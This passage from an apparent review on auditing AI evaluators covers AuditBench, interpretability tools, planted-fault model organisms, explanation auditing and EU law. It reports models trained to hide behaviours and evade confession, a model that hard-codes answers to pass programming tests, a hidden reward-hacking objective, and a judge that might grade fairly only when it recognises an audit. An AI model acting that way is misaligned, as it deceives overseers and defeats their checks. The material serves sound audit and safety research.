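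Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not patch or steer them, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The study therefore doesn't show whether patching or steering helps. Nobody knows the highest score a reader could reach either, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The tools also didn't help on the full set of 4,433 claims, so the filters don't explain the failure.

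The target models were also ordinary chatbots rather than evaluators. An LLM judge is the same kind of model with a grading prompt, so the result probably applies to it too. The result is less useful for auditing reward models, which the study didn't cover. Because a claim counts as true only if the change is at least 50 points, the test leaves out weaker influences, such as a preference for longer answers that decides only close comparisons.

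### Why the same tools find planted secrets

The tools did better in earlier tests, including the AuditBench benchmark, on models that researchers had trained to hide something. One set of these models hints at a secret word without stating it. In *Activation Oracles*, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Anthropic tested autoencoders on a model with a hidden motive for dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor that had an autoencoder but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

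Text inversion can't explain successes like these, because the secret isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared models that had different secret words but received the same message. A model's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

A planted secret stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues note that an auditor can often find it by looking for a concept that doesn't belong. The names "max" and "min" fit the conversation about randomNum, so an auditor learns nothing new from a tool that reports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) formalizes this point. Under its definition, reading activations can outperform reading the transcript only for knowledge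 that training put into the model and that the conversation doesn't contain.

Most known faults of LLM judges are of the "max" and "min" kind. Length, order, markdown and a date label are all in the prompt, and an auditor needs to know which of them changed the verdict. The tools might be more useful for finding a rule that someone deliberately trained into a judge. For example, they might reveal a preference for one company's products if the company's name came up in activations for texts that never mention it.

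Defenders of these tools often say that they are for suggesting causes, which an auditor then tests. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether autoencoders are needed for this, using four cases in which they had helped to explain a behaviour, including the replies in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, and someone who already knows the cause may describe the behaviour in a way that hints at it. But an auditor could ask for such guesses before training an autoencoder, which took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for Gemma 3 27B.

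### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

The same experiments were more useful as training data. The researchers showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a certain edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the answer that matched the experiment's result. They did this for Qwen3 8B, with about 37,000 questions, and for the much larger Qwen3.5 397B, with about 40,000.

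Both models then predicted their own behaviour better in situations the training hadn't covered. In one test, users asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly and added their own opinion. The model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3 8B always said yes, so it was right half the time. After training, it said yes for 82% of the verdicts that depended on the opinion and 9% of those that didn't. The larger model improved less on this test. Before training it always said no, and afterwards it recognised only 11% of the verdicts that depended on the opinion.

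When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3 8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen also predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Both had probably learned general patterns in how the target behaves, so the results don't show that the models had learned to inspect themselves. This is convenient for an auditor, because a separate model could learn to predict a judge's mistakes without the judge's cooperation or its weights.

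Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what the edits would do but made strong models' predictions worse, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. A company could therefore train a judge to give detailed, testable reasons that still mislead the most capable readers, unless those readers run the tests.

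### The price of running the experiment

Running the tests is cheap, with a full CHIVE investigation costing about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models. A lighter version with fewer experiments and 10 responses per edit costs about $0.90. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study, which has to produce 300 to 450 extra responses in the full version. With an expensive judge and long essays, those responses could cost more than the investigator. Karvonen and colleagues report that Qwen3.5 397B can do the investigator's job for less than a tenth of the price of Opus.

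An auditor could therefore use an AI agent to investigate why a judge called one answer about cooked rice "more thorough". The agent would propose a dozen edits to the answer, such as cutting the repetition, and run the judge 30 times on each edited version. This needs only query access, whereas all three tools need the judge's activations. If the agent's theory is wrong, the verdicts won't change as it predicted.

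The agent can still miss a cause if it doesn't test for it, or if a second cue masks it, as with the bonus for headings or bullet points. Some questions also can't be tested cleanly by editing the input. An auditor might want to know whether a judge graded fairly only because it had recognised the audit, but any edit that made the prompt look less like an audit could also affect the grading in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues consider such questions the most important use for tools that read activations, and they see the tools' failure on questions that can be checked as a bad sign for these harder ones.

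## Do explanations help auditors find faults?

An auditor often starts without a particular behaviour to explain, knowing only that the system may have a fault. To measure whether an explanation helps at that stage, researchers need a system with a fault that they know about and the auditors don't. They give the explanation to some auditors but not others, and the difference in how often the two groups find the fault is the explanation's uplift.

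Nobody has a full list of a real system's faults, so researchers usually plant a fault for auditors to find. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective, that is, to get high scores in ways its designers would not want. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

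That is good evidence that people with auditing tools can uncover something a model hides. But four teams are too few to show which tools helped. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 35% one takes about 170 audits in each group. Human auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer can't investigate the same model again.

### The AuditBench experiment

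Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, which they could restart from scratch as often as they liked. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One training set contained 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other contained 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models then confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them to evade the question. One version of this training used only examples of evasive answers, while the other also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with both ways of planting them and both kinds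 of evasion training produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

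Three of the tools elicit unusual text from a model. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. Each tool also had a version in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time.

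| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools explains anything. They make it easier to run the model on many inputs and read what comes out.

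Much of the best tool's success also comes from how the faults were trained into the models. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own odd behaviour may well write another one when given raw text to continue, but few real evaluators will have been trained on descriptions of their own faults.

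AuditBench itself relies on an LLM judge to decide whether any of the ten guesses matched the real behaviour. If the judge is too lenient, every tool's success rate is too high, though this affects comparisons between tools less than the rates themselves. The scoring rules are a bigger problem for applying the results to real audits. Wrong guesses weren't penalised as long as one of the ten was right, and every model had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in a sound system.

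### Tools that read or steer the internals

Five of the tools used the model's activations. Three were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer would already predict. The other two steered the model while it answered. One steering direction came from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and the other from the difference between replies that began with a confession and those that began with something bland.

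The table shows how the average success rate with these five tools compared with chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive examples only | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Evasive examples only | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

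Across all 56 models, the gains and losses cancel out almost exactly, in large part because of honesty steering. It often produced false admissions of faults, and the investigator spent its time on those. The other four tools average about 3 points above chat alone across all the models, and about 11 points above it on the models in the table's first row. Activation oracles and confession steering did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens made little difference on any kind of model.

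Each row covers only 14 models, so the row's average would rise by 7 points if the investigator went from never solving one model to always solving it. Sparse autoencoders produced about half that gain on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and identify the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs.

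Defenders of explanations hope for this kind of result, since the explanation suggested a topic that the auditor would rarely have raised. But with the same model, the auditor succeeded in 14 runs using activation oracles and in 15 using each of two prompt-writing tools, so an auditor without access to the weights could have done even better. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models that included this one, which may have inflated all of these figures.

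The models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing were the hardest to audit. On those models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If real faults are more like the ones in these models, the choice of tool may matter less than the averages suggest.

### Why good evidence can fail to help

Some tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour, yet the investigator did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

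The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The helper versions fixed this by trying many inputs automatically, which is why the same three techniques appear both above and below chat alone in the results.

At other times investigators relied on a tool too much. The test conversations came from Petri, an automated auditor, and focused on dramatic situations such as opportunities for sabotage. Investigators who could read the summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as those who couldn't. They found a model's tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found its strong concern for animals in only 37, compared with 60. A person who reads a report before looking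 at the system could just as easily focus on what the report emphasizes.

The investigator also sometimes had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the fault, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model grew steadily peppier during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

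Someone who already knows about the cheating can easily connect that programming feature to hard-coded answers. The researchers used a language model to check the quality of the evidence, and it had this advantage because they told it what the hidden behaviour was. An explanation can therefore look informative in a demonstration and still leave an auditor with no idea what to test.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) separates the information in an explanation from what its reader does with it, by comparing the reader's decisions with the best decisions anyone could make from the same explanation. In one experiment, the researchers trained two models on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The reader saw one to five of a model's most important sparse-autoencoder features and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

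The features contained enough information to help with this decision, and using more than three gave no further benefit. The reader, a language model (Qwen3 14B) standing in for a human auditor, didn't use them as well as it could have, which suggests that training readers might help. The task was much easier than AuditBench's because the question named the suspected fault. An auditor deciding whether a model learned from toxic comments knows what to look for in a list of features, while the investigator that missed the hard-coded answers didn't know what to look for.

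### How much depends on the way researchers plant the fault

Planted faults can be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a fault through narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of the network, whereas a fault that develops in ordinary training may be more spread out. Karvonen and colleagues reported that activation-reading tools provided no uplift on behaviours that nobody had planted, which is consistent with this concern.

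The training can also damage the model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 80 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, that other researchers had trained to apply a hidden yes-or-no rule, such as when to buy a car. These copies had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the original on the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of what the copies had lost.

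They then tried nine interpretability tools on both sets. The logit lens improved more at helping an AI agent work out a model's rule when that model had regained more general knowledge and conversational ability. In a second set of 19 models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens was also more successful on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but the models shared only three quirks and so are far from independent. The models in that set that were trained on documents also showed traces of their planted quirk in their activations on unrelated web pages. Such traces could help explain why the internal tools in AuditBench worked best on document-trained models.

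To keep more of a model's ordinary behaviour, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging its weights with those of the original model:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*ₜ

Here, *W*₀ are the original weights, *W*ₜ are the weights after the fault was trained in, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller *q* makes the model more natural but weakens the planted behaviour.

They also built a more realistic set of faulty models, which answer medical exam questions with a demographic bias. One tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another chooses more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chooses lower doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator again tended to find the bias more often in models that had stayed closer to the original model. Comparing tools on damaged models may therefore rank the tools wrongly, although these results are correlations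 and can't show exactly which damage mattered.

The researchers confirmed that each bias was present by using questions with and without the detail that triggers it. An auditor who already suspected a gender bias could do the same without a tool. It is harder to measure whether explanations help an auditor who hasn't thought of gender, because the auditor's instructions must not hint at it.

### People who review a model's decisions

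Most experiments with human readers test whether explanations help people make better decisions about individual cases, not whether they help auditors find faults. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases concerned card fraud, credit, income and risks in pregnancy. Reviewers saw the case and the model's risk score, then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence. For some cases they also saw the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high".

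The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight versions of the Shapley value. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across explanations.

| What replaces a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that fit the remaining features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from a similar case with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
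| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

No version reliably improved accuracy. All eight had confidence ratios above 1, and the first three in the table clearly raised confidence. More confidence without more accuracy is a warning sign of over-reliance, in which people accept a system's output when they should question it. Reviewers were also far more likely to make a wrong decision when the model's score was wrong. Over-reliance could explain this, but so could difficult cases that mislead both people and models.

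The study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations, so it doesn't prove that they were useless. For the version that uses zeros, the margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 times the odds of being right without an explanation. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the true figure with one could be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

The same version did best on the deletion test of faithfulness, but reviewers found it the most confusing. Across the study, none of the standard measures of explanation quality predicted greater clarity or confidence. A vendor's good deletion score therefore gives an auditor little reason to expect that people will understand the explanation.

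Researchers working with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tested whether explanations point reviewers to the right part of a case. IRS inspectors had audited randomly selected taxpayers line by line, so the researchers knew how much each line of a return contributed to the total under-reporting. They applied explanation methods to models that predict the total and checked whether the explanations recovered the amount for each line.

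Better models led to better explanations. But even with a theoretically perfect model of total misreporting, local explanations failed to capture the true risk on each line. Predicting misreporting directly for each line could be more accurate.

A faithful explanation can fail this test. Suppose people who hide business income also tend to claim large charitable deductions. A model that predicts the total may rely on the deduction, and an accurate attribution would then give it a large share. An inspector who took that share as a sign that the deduction was misreported would check it and find nothing wrong.

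Neither study asked people to find a fault in the model itself. Explanations may be better suited to that task, since they revealed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting".

### What explanations can save, and what users think of them

For simple models, researchers can calculate how much work an explanation saves. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied audits in which the auditor submits inputs and receives a verdict and an explanation, with the aim of learning whether a particular feature affects the verdict. They found that counterfactual explanations, which show a nearby input with the opposite verdict, are extremely helpful for auditing linear classifiers.

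A hypothetical essay grader passes an essay if 3*c* + *l* is at least 10, where *c* is a mark for content and *l* is the length in pages. It ignores the number of headings. An essay with *c* = 2 and *l* = 2 scores 8 and fails. An explanation gives the auditor the nearest essay that passes, which has *c* = 2.6, *l* = 2.2 and the same number of headings. Because each feature changes in proportion to its weight, the auditor can work out from this one explanation that content counts three times as much as length and headings don't count at all. Without it, the auditor would have to change the features and resubmit the essay until the verdict flipped.

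An LLM judge isn't linear, so the smallest edit that reverses one verdict may show only what matters near that answer. Yadav and colleagues also found that explanations significantly reduced the number of queries on average, but not in the worst case.

People who use explanations mostly think they help. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Fifteen said explanations had helped significantly, and another eleven said moderately. About half had used explanations for debugging. But fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

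These answers have the same weakness as the confidence ratings in the fraud study, since someone who can't check an explanation may find it helpful even when it is wrong. Participants in the GloVE study also rated its rules more useful but did not predict the classifier's outputs any better. A developer who fixed a bug with the help of an explanation has stronger evidence that it was useful, but the survey's figures don't separate these cases from the rest.

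Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves argue that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows", because people often produce them and then take no action. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and 56% as testing faithfulness, but only 11% as including a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88%. Evidence of usefulness is scarce because so few papers study users, but these figures don't measure how often explanations change what a company does. To measure that, somebody would have to follow a sample of explanations and record what happened next.

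### The missing trial on evaluators

It is hard to find trials in which auditors look for a planted fault in an LLM judge, reward model or safety classifier. The AuditBench models are chatbots, and the biased clinical models answer exam questions.

The car-buying models are the most similar to an AI evaluator, because they read a description and return a verdict according to a hidden rule. The original versions had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reason, which made it harder to audit than the retrained version. An evaluator trained only to output labels could be equally uninformative.

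*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for reward-model faults that nobody planted. It trains a language model to explain what a reward model prefers. The training uses tests of whether the reward rises when an answer shows more of the supposedly preferred behaviour and falls when it shows less. It then uses the explanations to identify possible biases and create new training data meant to reduce them. These tests can confirm a bias that the explainer proposes, but without a list of the reward model's real biases, nobody can count the ones it misses.

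A trial with a planted fault would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could train several reward models on the same pairs of answers, but alter the labels for some models so that answers recommending one company's products usually win. Auditors would not know which models were faulty. All of them could submit answers to the models within a fixed budget, and half would also see attributions or sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers would count the faults each group found and the sound models it wrongly flagged. Both groups would need a good tool for generating test answers, because an explanation that beats plain chat may still help less than a better set of questions. In AuditBench, such tools raised success by 16 to 22 points over plain chat.

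## Can an auditor rely on an explanation supplied by the party being audited?

In AuditBench, the investigator ran the tools itself. In practice, the company that runs an evaluator often produces the explanation too, and the auditor or the person affected only receives it. An auditor who computes a LIME explanation of a safety classifier chooses the settings and knows which system answered. If the auditor instead receives LIME's output in the company's report, they have to take the company's word for both.

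An LLM judge's rationale may come straight from the judge, or the company being audited may have selected it. An auditor who prompts the judge directly gets a reason that nobody has selected, although the company may still have written the judge's standing instructions. A pupil who receives a mark and a one-sentence explanation can't tell whether the judge, another model or a member of staff wrote the explanation.

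### Whose interests the explanation serves

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, the provider and the reader of an explanation want the same thing, as when developers debug their own reward model. In an adversarial setting, the reader may use the explanation against the provider. In their example, an applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know whether the refusal was discriminatory, and the bank would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest. An exam board facing appeals against an AI grader is in much the same position as the bank.

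Researchers have shown repeatedly that a provider can make a biased model's explanations look innocent. Even if every explanation is genuine, the provider has an incentive to choose the most flattering one and can do so, as Martens and colleagues warned. There may be many to choose from. For a common black-box model of credit risk, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a dataset with 20 features.

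An auditor can't judge an explanation by its appearance. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier that diagnosed breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

### Comparing many decisions

One person with one explanation can check very little, but a group could pool the decisions and explanations its members received and look for contradictions. If a pupil is told that essays like hers fail because they are short, but a very similar essay of the same length passed, something is wrong with the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases such a group would need.

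They treat the explanation of a case *x* as a pair. One part is a region *Rₓ* of similar cases, and the other is a simple rule *gₓ* that should give the same verdicts as the model *f* within that region. A gradient explanation, for example, implies a linear rule that holds in a small ball around *x*. The local loss is the share of cases in the region on which the rule and the model disagree:

*L*(*x*) = Pr[ *gₓ*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ ∈ *Rₓ* ]

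The auditor chooses a tolerance γ. The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose local loss reaches it:

*L*_γ = Pr[ *L*(*x*) ≥ γ ]

If γ is 10%, and 200 of every 1,000 pupils received an explanation whose rule is wrong about at least 10% of similar essays, the explainability loss is 0.2. An average of the local losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

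The auditor gets a random sample of cases with their verdicts and explanations, and cannot submit new ones. To estimate the local loss of one explanation, they need other cases from the sample that fall in its region, and these run out quickly. Suppose an explanation covers essays that resemble the pupil's on every feature, half of all essays resemble hers on any one feature, and the features are independent. Each additional feature then halves the expected number of sampled essays in the region.

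| Features | Share of essays in the region | Other essays in the region, from a sample of 1,000 | Sample needed for ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 31 | about 320 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 | about 10,200 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.001 | about 10.5 million |

With 20 features, only about one explanation in a thousand would have another essay to compare it with. Real features are correlated, which would put more essays in each region, but counting half of all essays as similar is generous.

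Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor can't avoid this by combining the cases more cleverly. Let λ be the share of cases in the smallest region. The required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With a much smaller sample, any method the auditor uses will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. They also describe a method that works with a sample proportional to 1/λ, so an auditor can check explanations that cover large regions.

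A provider could therefore help by explaining larger regions, but this may be impossible for some models. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model classifies the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies to a ball-shaped region is either wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in that region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all cases. With 10 features, that limit is 1 case in 19,683.

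Explanations of text are probably even harder to compare. LIME's neighbourhood of an answer consists of copies with words missing, and another real answer will almost never match one. SHAP doesn't fit the definition, because it is unclear what region or rule a set of Shapley values implies. "More thorough" doesn't specify a region either. An explanation that passed the comparison could still mislead in some other way, since Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

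### Choosing the inputs

An auditor may instead be able to submit their own inputs, as in *XAudit*, where Yadav and colleagues assume that the provider answers truthfully. The simplest way to find out whether a feature affects the verdict is then to submit pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature until one pair gets two different verdicts. If 1% of possible pairs would get different verdicts, about 300 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding one. This method works for any kind of model and uses no explanations.

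A single counterfactual explanation is enough to show whether a linear classifier uses a feature, as it did for the essay grader that ignored headings and passed essays when 3*c* + *l* was at least 10, where *c* is content and *l* is length. The explanation gives the smallest change that reaches the classifier's decision boundary. Because the boundary is flat, that change is perpendicular to it, so a feature with no weight stays the same.

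For decision trees, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the verdict, rather than a counterfactual. If the feature appears on the path, the tree uses it. Otherwise, the auditor changes the input so that it takes a different branch somewhere along the path, and reads the new path. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but for the deepest trees in the experiment, the auditor explored much less on average over 1,000 runs.

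| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Anchors are less informative. An anchor describes a region around the input where the verdict stays the same, such as "any essay under one page fails". In the worst case, the whole region lies on the side of the input away from the boundary, and the auditor learns no more than from the verdict alone. With typical anchors on the income data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate a linear model's weights.

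These savings depend on the provider's honesty. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor can't detect a provider that answers every query from a different model. If the verdicts are real but the explanations may not be, the auditor can test the explanations. Submitting the supplied counterfactual takes one query and shows whether the verdict flips. Showing that no closer input flips it is harder. Suppose the essay grader fails an essay with *c* = 2 and *l* = 2, and the provider's search stops early and returns *c* = 2 and *l* = 4. That essay does pass, but an auditor who took it for the nearest passing essay would conclude that content doesn't count.

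To test an anchor, the auditor samples cases from the region it covers and counts the exceptions. With 95% confidence, 185 queries are enough to measure the exception rate to within 10 percentage points, however many features there are. Measuring it to within 1 point could take about 18,400 queries. An auditor who uses no explanations can find a feature that matters in 1% of pairs with about 600. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who expects lies to ignore the anchors and test pairs. Bordt and colleagues similarly conclude that an examiner with enough access to test the explanations would usually do better to test the decisions.

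The one-query method doesn't work on an LLM judge, because the judge isn't linear and there is no agreed distance between texts to define the "nearest" winning answer. An auditor can still use the method of random pairs if they repeat each query, and the experiments that swapped the labels on two stories were a version of it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's result applies mainly to pupils and campaign groups, who see only past decisions, since a company that rents a judge can run as many queries as it will pay for.

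### How much access is enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, where the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. Each further kind of access lets the auditor recompute another kind of explanation instead of accepting the provider's.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Past decisions with their explanations | Contradictions between similar cases, if there are any similar cases |
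| Repeated queries | Claims that a cue changed the verdict; LIME and SHAP |
| Probabilities of the possible verdicts | Effects too small to flip the verdict |
| Gradients | Gradient attributions and integrated gradients |
| Weights and activations | Patching, circuits, sparse autoencoders |
| Training data and documentation | Whether the training data could have taught the model the suspected fault |

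Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is not enough for a thorough audit. Queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because the auditor will never try every input. Their example is a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such tailoring than any number of ordinary-looking answers.

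The same test could help check whether an essay grader favours girls or boys. It can give evidence that the grader doesn't use a pupil's sex, but it can't show that the grader does, because a grader may encode that information without using it. A classifier may also be too simple to find information that the grader does use.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) is a reply from someone whose company audits algorithms. Her audits use all the historical data she can get, so she sees how a system treated real people instead of guessing at revealing inputs. She accepts that this doesn't locate the cause of a fault, but considers that a job for whoever repairs the system. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind what its reasoning looks like, and she calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

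Her method suits an essay grader with years of past marks, if the auditor has an independent measure of the essays' quality. It suits a reward model less well because training pushes a language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The texts that matter most may therefore look unlike anything in the historical data, as the goblins did. An auditor then has to generate new texts, although this doesn't necessarily require access to the weights. The most successful tools in AuditBench worked through the model's inputs and outputs.

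Casper and colleagues also answer the objection that deeper access would expose trade secrets. A company could let auditors run their own analyses on its servers without copying the weights, or have them work on site, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors from about 80 countries already do at nuclear facilities. Either way, auditors could compute integrated gradients or patch activations themselves, without relying on the company's results.

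### Proving where an explanation came from

An auditor who sends queries learns about the model that answers them, which may not be the one that graded the pupils. Cryptography offers a partial solution. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the provider first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it then sends the customer a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The proof discloses nothing else about the weights. The provider and the customer each contribute a random number to the choice of altered copies of the input, so the provider can't keep drawing new copies until it likes the result.

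Producing a proof took just over a minute and checking it took a tenth of a second, but the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features. The proof guarantees only that the explanation is a genuine LIME explanation, with all of LIME's weaknesses. It does not protect against a provider that tampered with the model before committing to it.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for real reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but it proves the score rather than an explanation. The proof shows that the score came from the registered weights and belongs to the right request. It takes 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. The proof system works with rounded numbers, so the proved version agrees with the original reward model on only 93.5% to 99% of pairs. Liao and colleagues state that the proof doesn't show that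 the reward model is unbiased.

Extending this to explanations would be slow. *ExpProof* used 300 altered copies for each explanation. If a provider had to prove 300 reward scores one after another at these speeds, one LIME explanation would take 4 to 17 hours. That might be acceptable for a disputed payment, but not for every score.

### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues write in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that this right covers decisions that use the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, with some exceptions. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

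The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement may not cover it. But the right applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply yet. The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, separately requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

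Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so an AI essay grader in a European school would probably fall under Article 86. Most evaluators used in AI development probably would not, because a reward model that trains a chatbot, or a judge that ranks models on a benchmark, makes no decision about a person. The same evaluator could fall under the article in another use. Liao and colleagues describe a marketplace where a reward model scores workers' responses and the score determines their pay. Annex III also covers some systems that evaluate workers, so one of these workers might have a claim under Article 86.

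The kind of explanation that would satisfy the law is less clear. Damen and colleagues, of the consultancy Protiviti, argue that the Act implicitly calls for techniques such as LIME and SHAP. But Article 86 doesn't name a technique, and an account of the main elements of a decision need not contain an attribution. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Bordt and colleagues interpret the draft of that article as requiring less than computer scientists mean by an explanation. A report by the US standards agency NIST, quoted by Casper and colleagues, sets a higher standard. Under that standard, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process, which is close to faithfulness.

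Article 86 makes the organisation that made the decision, such as the school, responsible for explaining it. If the school rents its AI grader from a supplier, it may only be able to pass on what the supplier tells it. Under Article 85, the pupil can also complain to a market surveillance authority, which is better placed to ask the supplier for access.
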